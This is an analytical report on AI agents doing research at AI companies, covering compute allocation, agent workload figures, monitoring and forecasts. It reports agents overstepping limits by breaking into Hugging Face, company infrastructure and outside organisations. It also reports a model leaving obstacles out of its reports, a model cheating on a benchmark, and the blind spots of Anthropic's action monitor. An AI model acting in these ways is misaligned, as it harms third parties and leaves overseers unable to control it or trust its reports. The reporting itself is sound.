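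*Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when a pilot experiment is worth running. After each experiment, the system records what it tried, under which conditions, what happened, and what this implies for later choices. When a new idea comes up, it searches these records. If they contain enough evidence to decide, it pursues, revises or rejects the idea straight away. If they don't, it identifies the missing evidence and designs a small pilot to collect only that.

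On 25 machine-learning research topics, the system scored 0.674 overall, against 0.596 for the best of three rival systems, and used 11.4% fewer tokens than that rival. Most of the gain came from drawing conclusions that the results supported, where it scored 0.582 against 0.442. Its code was slightly worse. A language model did the grading. The saving was measured in tokens, so the effect on GPU time could be larger or smaller.

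The system starts every topic with no records, whereas a human expert brings years of experience. Keeping records from earlier projects would narrow that difference, but old lessons can mislead when conditions change. *Research is exploration*, a comment in an online debate about AI progress, describes taste as a stock of experience that becomes less useful as the field changes. For instance, a lesson about filtering data for small models may be wrong for models a hundred times larger.

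### Good choices and rejected papers

The two models that wrote the rejected shadow-evaluation papers also took part in TasteVal. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the final score of the best experts, and GPT-5.6 Sol came within 8% of it. The models' age can't explain why they did so much better on TasteVal than in the shadow evaluation, though newer models may well write better papers.

One likely reason is that TasteVal gives agents a score to improve, while on an open question they have to do that part of the research themselves. Agents may also manage time and money poorly, which matters less on TasteVal because its rules settle much of this for them. Finally, the graders may have been stricter than any scoring program would be.

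A new set of shadow evaluations could separate these explanations by giving the same agent the same question in several versions.

| What the agent gets in addition to the question | What better papers would suggest |
|---|---|
| A metric and test data chosen by the original authors | It had trouble deciding what to measure |
| Software that enforces the budget and reserves part of it for a fresh start | It managed time and money badly |
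| The approach that the original authors took | It had trouble finding a good direction |

The graders shouldn't know which version they are reading. Researchers new to the topic should also attempt the plain question with the same budget. If the researchers' papers also failed, the standard was probably too high for six days of work. Testing ten questions in four versions, including the plain one, would take 40 agent runs and 40 careful reviews by people who know the subject. At the earlier budget of $3,000 per run, model use would cost up to $120,000.

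A cheaper first step would be to have experts attempt the four TasteVal tasks without the scorer. If their results also fell by half, losing the scorer would hurt people as much as models, so it couldn't explain why models fall behind people on open questions. If the experts' results hardly fell, the models' weakness would more likely be in deciding what to measure.

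## When is a project worth the compute it would use?

Even when an agent picks sensible experiments, they use GPUs that other people's experiments could use. Before giving the agent 10,000 GPU-hours, a company needs some idea of how often the agent's projects succeed, what a success is worth, how much harm a mistake would do, and what other people would do with the same machines.

### How much compute goes to experiments

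AI companies spend most of their development compute on work other than the final training of their models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. About 10% of that went to the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports similar shares for final training at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%), which disclosed their spending when they went public.

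The OpenAI estimate is rough because it relies on investor documents from September 2024, which projected the last quarter of the year, and on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. It also doesn't separate experiments from the other uses, so nobody outside the company knows how much the experiments alone cost.

Compute has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and attributes about half of the company's compute that year to research and development. Half of that capacity would provide 10,000 H100-hours in under a minute.

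Researchers still run short of compute. Goldman (2026) reports in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called allocating GPUs at the company "pain and suffering". Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied research at Nvidia, told Goldman that finding compute for his teams is now one of his main jobs, because Nvidia has often already sold the chips they want.

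### How companies divide it

Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, allocated chips through an internal market. Each researcher received credits to buy chips, whose price rose and fell with demand. Former employees say in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) that some researchers pooled their credits or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

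Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but less is available while the company trains a large model. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, says one such run in 2024 led the company to pause some projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work. He also says researchers who want more compute now favour short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main model. Dai and most of the others who describe these problems have left to found their own companies, so they may be more critical than their former colleagues.

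OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that those who didn't work on language models were often refused credits or given too little to validate their research. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, describes the system more favourably in the interview *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026). He says leaders give large shares of compute to three to five bets in each part of the research organisation, and managers also get pools they can divide as they like. Chen uses each round of allocation to ask whether the company's priorities are still right.

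A public promise doesn't guarantee compute either. OpenAI said it would give 20% of the compute it had secured to Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it received far less.

### The decision as a formula

A project merits its compute if

pV − C − R − qL > B

where

- p is the chance of a correct and useful result, and V is the value of that result;
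- C is the cost of the compute, including the agent's tokens;
- R is the cost of checking the work;
- q is the chance that the project produces a false result and somebody accepts it, and L is the resulting loss;
- B is the value of the best other use of the same GPUs, after subtracting that project's own costs in the same way.

Companies can look up C, but they have to estimate everything else. Brain's market gave researchers a rough guide to B, since the price reflected how much their colleagues wanted the same chips. Where executives allocate compute, someone has to estimate B by comparing proposals.

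If a project and its alternative would use the same number of GPU-hours, their GPU bills are the same, so the price of GPUs doesn't affect which one is the better choice. A lower price may still lead a company to rent more GPUs.

### 40 GPU-hours and 10,000 GPU-hours

Suppose an agent proposes two projects on filtering near-duplicate web pages. The small one would use 40 GPU-hours to test a filter on a tiny model. The large one would use 10,000 GPU-hours to test a filter on a model big enough that the company could use the results to choose the data for its next major training run.

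The numbers in the table are assumptions. The price of $3 per GPU-hour is between two published H100 prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives $2.35 for one-year contracts in March 2026, and Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026* gives one cloud provider's on-demand price as $3.49. The large project's token bill matches the model budget in the shadow evaluations.

| | Small project | Large project |
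|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct and useful result, p | 20% | 20% |
| Value of that result, V | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected value, pV | $600 | $60,000 |
| GPU cost at $3 an hour | $120 | $30,000 |
| Agent's tokens | $100 | $3,000 |
| Checking, R | $100 | $4,000 |
| Chance of accepting a false result, q | 10% | 10% |
| Loss from a false result, L | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss, qL | $100 | $20,000 |
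| Left after all costs | $180 | $3,000 |
| Best other use of the GPUs, B | $100 | $25,000 |
| Lowest p that justifies the project | 17% | 27% |

The small project passes. The large one fails even though it earns more than it costs, because the same GPUs could run 250 other small trials worth $100 each, or $25,000 in total. The last row of the table comes from solving the formula for p, which gives p = (C + R + qL + B) / V.

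The large project fails because its value is only 100 times the small project's while the loss from a false result is 200 times as high, not simply because it is larger. It uses 250 times as much GPU time, and if its value were also 250 times as high, at $750,000, it would easily pass with the same 20% success rate.

 

Both assumptions are plausible for research. Value tends to grow more slowly than GPU time because extra compute usually brings diminishing returns, as it did for the experts on TasteVal. Losses can grow quickly because people base larger decisions on larger experiments. A false result from the small project might waste another small trial, but a false result from the large project could lead people to use the wrong data in a model that costs millions to train.

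Measuring an agent's success rate also takes far less compute on small projects. Fifty small trials use 2,000 GPU-hours and are enough to estimate a 20% success rate to within about 11 percentage points. Fifty large trials would use 500,000 GPU-hours. A manager therefore has to approve the first large projects with little direct evidence, and a good record on small trials may not carry over to large ones.

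### Why cheap tokens change little

If tokens were free, the small project would earn $280 instead of $180. But the value of the next-best small trial would also rise, from $100 to $200 if its token bill is the same, so the agent would still need a 17% success rate.

Free tokens would raise the lowest acceptable success rate for the large project from 27% to 35%. This is because the project would save $3,000, while the 250 small trials competing with it would save $25,000 in total.

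Inside an AI company, token use isn't entirely separate from GPU use, because the agents' models run on similar chips. Catanzaro told Goldman that his team uses AI heavily and mainly complains that its usage limits are too low.

### Pilots and early stopping

A pilot can make the large project worthwhile. Suppose the pilot costs $2,000, including 500 GPU-hours, and is as accurate as the earlier pilot for filters (80% of good ideas pass, and 25% of bad ones). Out of 100 proposals like the large one, the pilot would pass 16 of the 20 that would succeed and 20 of the 80 that would fail. Of the 36 that go ahead, 44% would succeed, well above the 27% that the project needs.

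With the pilot and the other numbers unchanged, the average proposal earns about $25,500 after all costs and uses 4,100 GPU-hours, which would have been worth about $10,300 elsewhere. Without the pilot, it earned $3,000 and used GPU time worth $25,000 elsewhere.

This works only if the small test predicts the result of the large one. A pilot that passed good and bad projects equally often would leave the success rate at 20% and waste $2,000. DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis says in The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* that researchers need many chips to test new ideas "at a big enough scale". The OpenAI researchers who received too little compute to validate their work had the same problem.

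Stopping failing runs early can help even without a separate pilot. If three quarters of the failing runs show clear signs of failure after a quarter of their GPU time, stopping them at that point saves an average of 4,500 GPU-hours per project. The large project then earns $16,500 from GPU time worth $13,750 elsewhere, so it is narrowly worth running. But someone has to stop the runs, and agents on ComputeWise often let hopeless ones finish.

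### Checking the result

R and q are both small when a program can check the result, such as whether a training script runs faster. They are larger for a claim that a filter improves training data, because a person has to read the code, look for leaked test questions and decide whether the measure was a good one.

Repeating an experiment is the most direct way to check whether its result was luck, but it doubles the GPU bill. Companies can spend less by repeating only the experiments whose results look good. In the large project, about 30% of runs would look good (20% correctly and 10% falsely), so the repeats would cost $9,000 on average and take GPU time worth another $7,500 elsewhere. They could prevent up to $20,000 in expected losses, so they are barely worthwhile.

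Repeating a run also catches only some mistakes. If a bug makes the filter delete every short document, the filter will delete them again in the second run.

### Errors shared by many copies

A company can ask several copies of a model to review one another's work, but they may all miss the same flaws. If each copy missed 30% of serious flaws and their mistakes were unrelated, only 2.7% of those flaws would get past three reviewers.

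Now suppose that 20% of flaws are of a kind the model never notices, and that each copy independently misses one in eight of the rest. One copy still misses 30%, but three copies together miss 20.2%, and a hundred miss 20%. Reviewers beyond the third use more compute but hardly reduce q.

Shared errors can also increase L. If each of 250 small trials has an independent 10% chance of producing a false result that somebody accepts, about 25 will do so, and some of those results will probably look odd next to the rest. But if all 250 trials rely on the same faulty scoring script, they can all be wrong in the same direction, and a researcher could mistake their agreement for strong confirmation.

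Human teams also share code and assumptions, but their members usually differ more than copies of one model do. A model from another developer, a human reviewer, or a test built on a different principle can catch some of the mistakes that copies share. Using another developer's model doesn't fully solve the problem, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on the same question in the shadow evaluations.

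### When many cheap attempts pay

Low success rates are normal in research, and a rare success can justify the compute used on many failures. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, Chen gives the example of reasoning, which means training models to work through a problem at length before answering. He recalls people at OpenAI asking why they should pursue it when the existing approach worked so well. If OpenAI had used the sceptics' estimate of p, it might have rejected what became one of its most important projects.

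The formula can also undervalue failures if V counts only positive results, because a clear negative result may save other teams from trying the same idea. Still, the success of reasoning doesn't show that an agent's long shots deserve the same support. It is one success that people remember, and researchers with strong records backed it.

A project with a low success rate is easier to justify when each attempt is cheap and a program can check whether it succeeded. Suppose an agent is trying to write a faster GPU program. Each attempt costs $5 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success is worth $3,000. If the agent stops at the first success or after 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding and spends about $475 on average, for an expected profit of about $2,400.

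If a person had to check every attempt, at $100 each, the same search would lose about $7,100. The scoring program doesn't have to be perfect, though. If it wrongly passed 2% of the bad attempts, about two thirds of the passing attempts would be bad, but a person would have to check only about three passing attempts for each real success.

Idle GPUs also lower the success rate a project needs. If a company has already paid for machines that nobody else wants overnight, both the GPU cost and B are close to zero, and the small project in the table needs a success rate of only 10%.

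But making many attempts helps only if the attempts differ. In the ResearchGym study, more than 20 runs on one problem all used the same basic method. If 300 attempts at the GPU program contained only ten distinct ideas, each with a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one would succeed would fall from 95% to about 10%, and the search would lose money.

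## What do AI companies let agents do with their compute?

The funding formula depends on success rates and losses that AI companies mostly don't publish, but OpenAI and Anthropic now release figures on how much research work agents do for them and how often people have to help. Agents at both companies write, start and monitor experiments on company GPUs, while people mostly decide what the experiments are for. In 2026, both companies withdrew some access after agents went beyond what people had authorised.

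### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has an automated research intern, based on its own measurements. People still choose the intern's tasks, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

OpenAI's August figure was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, so a researcher who runs four agents for six hours uses three agent-workdays, regardless of whether the agents' work is any good. In May, the agents' total running time was still below the staff's total working time. The November figure of 5.7 is an average per researcher over calendar days, including weekends, so it isn't directly comparable with 3.1.

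These agents use a lot of compute before they start any experiment. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of tokens a day in mid-August. By October that had risen to $2,400, according to the company's November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, and the top tenth of users each spent at least $23,000 a day. At $3 per H100-hour, $2,400 would rent 800 H100-hours, enough for five training runs in the near-copies study. (The list price presumably includes a profit, so the agents' real use of compute is lower.)

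OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by the six stages of research in Epoch AI's list of tasks. In January, the agents used most of their tokens on code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, especially technical help and run monitoring. Attendance fell at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

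High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but tokens are a poor measure of influence. An instruction such as "Test the strictest filter on the large model" takes only a few tokens, while the code to carry it out may take thousands. An agent could therefore suggest most of a team's experiments even if planning stayed a small share of the tokens.

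Agents also needed help with longer work. OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. Over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that needs one correction in such a task can still save a researcher most of a day. But if the researcher leaves it running overnight on 64 GPUs, the correction may come too late to avoid wasting compute.

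### What agents finish on their own

The November update counts tasks that agents completed without help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary much more between particular kinds of work, according to OpenAI's figures and two others reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

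| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models | 25% |

Launching a run commits GPUs in a way that monitoring one doesn't. An agent monitoring the near-copies study has to notice that a run has crashed or that its training error has stopped falling, both of which appear in the logs. An agent launching it has to pick the right data, settings and code version. If it starts a run with the wrong filter, the GPUs will run without error for twenty hours and produce a useless model. OpenAI's agents could launch a run without help about one time in three, so there is good reason for a person to check the settings first.

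TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives agents' success rates as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These rates don't fit a simple division between engineering, which agents are good at, and judgement, which they lack. The tasks may differ in difficulty, however, since a request for analysis can be as simple as plotting two runs on one chart, while new serving code has to work inside a large existing system.

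OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if researchers began to hand over harder work, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail. The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable for a success rate, but it probably excluded open-ended questions more often than bug fixes, since the outcome of an open-ended question is often uncertain.

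OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 18, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

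This evidence comes from a few people's memories, and people may not notice how much an agent has shaped an idea they think of as their own. The evidence does suggest that an agent can make an important contribution without any authority over compute, because in both pretraining examples a person could reject the suggestion. Some staff complained that agents lack research taste and that their work needs close review before anyone scales it up. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay better than agents at generating ideas for long.

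### Claude's 26%

Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development in August, according to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Leading is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes level 3 as an AI system doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and level 5 as a system that would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution with no person involved.

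In the near-copies study, a researcher working at level 3 might ask Claude for the filter, check it, ask for the training settings, check those, and then have Claude start the runs. At level 4, the researcher might ask Claude to find out whether near-copies hurt the models, and might then check on its progress. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 3 or higher, so about two thirds was at level 3. No area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

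According to Anthropic's post on the index, Claude models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A model may judge another version of itself generously. The records may also omit how many times staff corrected an agent before its result looked good. The step between levels 3 and 4 can exaggerate a change. If people once checked most tasks every hour and now check them every two hours, a rater could move a large share of the work up a level at once, even though the agents improved only gradually.

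An outside review supports the general picture. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data and interviewed staff from August 12 to October 29, mainly to learn how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Staff told METR that research advanced mostly through AI assistance, not fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* also reports. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

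Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In the same reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic has also reported that in one week in July, about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. Within the AI-driven part of that research and development, the share was about 12%. One week is a short sample, and Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, relays Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much compute. The figures show what agents worked on, but like the 26%, they don't show how many GPU-hours an agent may commit without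 asking.

### Asking the staff

Developers also ask their own researchers what the models can do. For its safety reports, Anthropic surveyed staff who used Claude heavily about whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Their answers mattered less while models were failing automated tests of research ability, because the failures were enough to show that the models couldn't do the job. In November 2025, a LessWrong post by wunan quoted the researcher Hjalmar Wijk's observation that Anthropic considered all its tests of AI research ability close to saturation for Claude Opus 4.5. The case that the model was still short of a dangerous level therefore depended much more on staff opinions.

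METR (2026) found that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and criticised its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

A small survey can miss a minority view. For example, if a company asked twenty randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague and all of them said no, up to 14% of its researchers could still think it could (at 95% confidence). If the company asked only its heaviest users, even this range might not apply to the rest.

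The question about replacement is also coarse. A junior researcher has to learn an unfamiliar codebase, ask for help at the right time and remember what went wrong last month. If a model can't do one of these things, everyone may answer "no" even though it does most of the job's daily work. METR similarly criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

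Staff estimates of how much more they get done with AI have also risen quickly. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median of about 2x in November 2025. In March 2026, the median among 130 research staff was about 4x with Claude Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated about 12x on average in informal Slack polls. These polls reached different people and may not have asked the same question, so the sixfold rise is only a rough indication.

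METR called the Slack answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because a gain for one person doesn't carry over to a whole company. METR's own staff may have answered more carefully in its survey of how AI changes the value of people's work, where they gave lower estimates than any other group it examined (METR, 2026). METR suspects this is because they remember earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

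OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Researchers at OpenAI compete for compute, so their willingness to give up nearly a third of it is stronger evidence that they value the agents than simply calling them useful. But the offer was hypothetical, and it shows only that people value agents working under their direction. Researchers could value agents this highly and still not let them decide what to run on the remaining compute.

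### Projects handed over almost whole

Anthropic has gone further in a few projects. In the automated weak-to-strong study that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presented in April, for example, the agents designed every experiment. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days, while the human comparison took seven. Agent time cost roughly $22 an hour.

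The agents' score was the share of the performance gap they recovered:

gap recovered = (trained model's result − weak supervisor's result) / (strong model's result with correct answers − weak supervisor's result)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75% without those answers recovers 0.75 of the gap. The agents could test an idea, check this score and move on to the next idea, much as they would on RE-Bench.

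In August, Anthropic described a broader project in which automated researchers tried to correct ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves contrary to its developers' intentions. The failures included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with prompts designed to get around safety training. For each failure, the agents had to find a training method that improved the model's behaviour on a target benchmark without making it less capable, and they succeeded for all ten.

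Anthropic scored this project by "safety headroom closed", the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that a method eliminates. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. If the original model behaved honestly in 60% of test cases, those scores would mean honest behavior in 94% and 68%. According to the summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the human result came from experienced researchers' ideas. The agents improved their methods through repeated testing, so some of their lead may come from more rounds of feedback rather than better ideas.

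Anthropic also checked for overfitting by testing the best methods on benchmarks it had withheld from the agents and on Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long conversations in which someone tries to make a model misbehave. The methods passed both tests and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used. This is better evidence than the weak-to-strong study provided, because that study's method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. But these larger models may still be far smaller than the ones Anthropic sells.

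OpenAI's clearest example is its work on the software that runs its models for customers. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve this software and reduced the cost of serving by 20%. If that cost is proportional to the number of GPUs, serving the same customers now takes 20% fewer GPUs, so the agent's work freed compute for other uses. It is unclear from the quote how much of the work people did.

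This result is possible despite the 25% success rate for writing serving code without help, because engineers can time new code, confirm that the model's answers haven't changed, and discard the three attempts in four that fail.

All three projects had some way to score results. The two Anthropic projects had purpose-built measures, and cost was a natural measure for the serving software. None of the projects left the agent to decide what would count as success, which the shadow evaluations did. The projects show that a company will give agents considerable freedom over experiments when it has a number to check and can afford to lose the whole budget. The entire weak-to-strong study cost $18,000, less than the median OpenAI researcher's agents use in eight days at list prices.

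### Access withdrawn in 2026

Scoring agents' work can help with doubts about their competence, but not with doubts about whether they will misuse their access. In July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI found that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted or paused several kinds of work.

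| Date in 2026 | Company | Reason | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI | Agents had compromised research infrastructure | Shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tight restrictions |
| After the July incident | OpenAI | Training environments and monitoring needed to be more secure | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
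| August 7 | OpenAI | Early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Allowed Astra to run only in higher-security research environments |
| August 31 (announced) | Anthropic | Claude models had breached outside organisations during tests | Halted external hacking evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks |
| September 20 to 25 | OpenAI | An agent in a training run had contacted an outside chatbot | Stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
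| September 28 (reported) | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved the public release planned for October |

The Anthropic entry draws on the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the September 20 entry draws on a Press Trust of India report. OpenAI also permanently deactivated the internal research model behind the July attack, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 1*.

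Most of these measures affected models in training or under test. These models also act as agents, because reinforcement learning has them practise tasks with tools in simulated workplaces. Researchers' everyday use of coding agents kept growing, with the median researcher's use rising from $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 in October, even though the September pause covered tool use by the most capable models.

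In the week after the August 7 restriction, the GPUs that OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in this work, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had other uses ready for the compute, so OpenAI lost much less than the full value of the displaced experiments. A company therefore loses less by restricting one model than it might seem, but the restriction also barely reduces the amount of AI training.

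The July 20 shutdown had a larger effect. Training compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new restrictions. Between July 20 and August 6, more than half of the GPU time in Astra-class experiments went to testing safety and security improvements.

Outsiders learned of some problems late. In early September, Fortune reported on an incident that OpenAI had not made public, in which a different group of its agents appeared to have seized control of a page on a German wiki. The number of publicly reported pauses is therefore a minimum, and a company that reports more pauses than its competitors may just be more open about them.

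### Watching 30,000 agents

In August, about 30,000 Anthropic agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds, and can block it. The monitor made more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those.

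This arrangement lets agents work without a person approving each step, since such approval would be impossible at this scale. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents almost always behaved well or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. Anthropic's figures also don't include how many of the blocked actions were harmful. And a monitor is unlikely to block an action that looks harmless by itself, such as starting a training run, even if the run can't answer the research question.

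Anthropic's experience with its models before release is a reason for caution. In a follow-up on the hacking incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and it found no single root cause. The company has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up that can't be solved within the permitted limits. An agent passes this exercise by giving up. A research agent also needs to give up when its experiment won't fit its budget, but the agent earns no credit for this on an ordinary benchmark.

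### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because it lacked ability. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. thezvi, in *AI #188*, attributes the decision to alignment failures and notes that OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A decision not to release a model doesn't show whether the company's own researchers may use it, since the company can keep it for internal work under stricter controls.

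Seven weeks after that report, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It is OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a category for models that could speed up AI research. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying it strengthened its internal security in response to risks including unauthorised behaviour by the model.

On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Suppose it ran the near-copies study and one of the three runs with the strictest filter crashed. If it restarted the run on slightly different data and didn't mention this, the team would compare the three results without knowing that one came from different data. The team could then choose the wrong filter for a much larger run, even though the agent had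 stayed within its GPU budget and done nothing that a monitor for hacking should block.

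## How far do benchmark gains speed up AI research?

OpenAI's count of agent-workdays and Anthropic's 26% measure the amount of research that agents do, but not how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. Several forecasters have tried to estimate that speedup from benchmark scores, because benchmarks are the longest record of what AI systems can do.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is the best-known attempt to relate benchmark gains to progress in AI research. It is part of the research behind AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Using a method they call "benchmarks and gaps", Lifland and Jurkovic predict when agents will saturate RE-Bench, list the differences between its tasks and real research engineering, and estimate how long agents will take to overcome each difference.

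### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

The forecast ends with a "superhuman coder", a system that does all the coding in AI research but doesn't have to choose the experiments. A company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of RE-Bench's seven tasks because an agent with enough attempts could succeed on the scaling-law task by luck, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on the restricted-architecture task. They counted the other five as saturated once an agent averaged 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could reach with eight hours per task. The best agent in spring 2025 scored about 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores up to then, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

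They expected an agent with that score to need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour jobs. So they described a series of harder milestones, each including all the earlier ones, and estimated the months between them at the 2024 pace of progress. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

| What the agent must learn to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
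| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of 500,000 lines or more | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

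The sums are very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval for month-long projects alone runs from 2 to 144 months. Adding the medians also underestimates the total, because each gap has some chance of taking a very long time to close.

The calendar time would be shorter than these estimates, because better AI systems would speed up the research that closes the later gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that better algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and more compute for the other half. They expect AI to speed up algorithmic progress by 5% to 60% when agents saturate RE-Bench, and in Lifland's central estimate a superhuman coder would speed it up 8.5-fold. If the overall pace rises smoothly between those two points, Lifland's estimate of 42.5 months falls to about 20 calendar months. So about half of the original estimate depends on how much the intermediate systems speed up research,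 which RE-Bench doesn't measure.

### The price of losing the score

The estimates for vague goals differ most in absolute terms and matter most for deciding whether to trust agents with compute. RE-Bench agents rely on the scoring program far more than people do. The FutureSearch forecasters point out that agents ran it 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

Jurkovic estimated that keeping the best of many attempts was equivalent to four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench, and that this covered about a third of the feedback gap, so the whole gap would be 12 to 24 months. He expected agents that could handle very long projects to have closed half of it already, which leaves 6 to 12 months. His median in the table is only 3 months because he also lowered the bottom of his range to half a month, in case training on easily scored tasks carries over to others.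 The model uses the geometric mean of the two ends of the range as the median, and √(0.5 × 18) is 3. Allowing for a small chance of very quick progress therefore reduced his central estimate by at least half.

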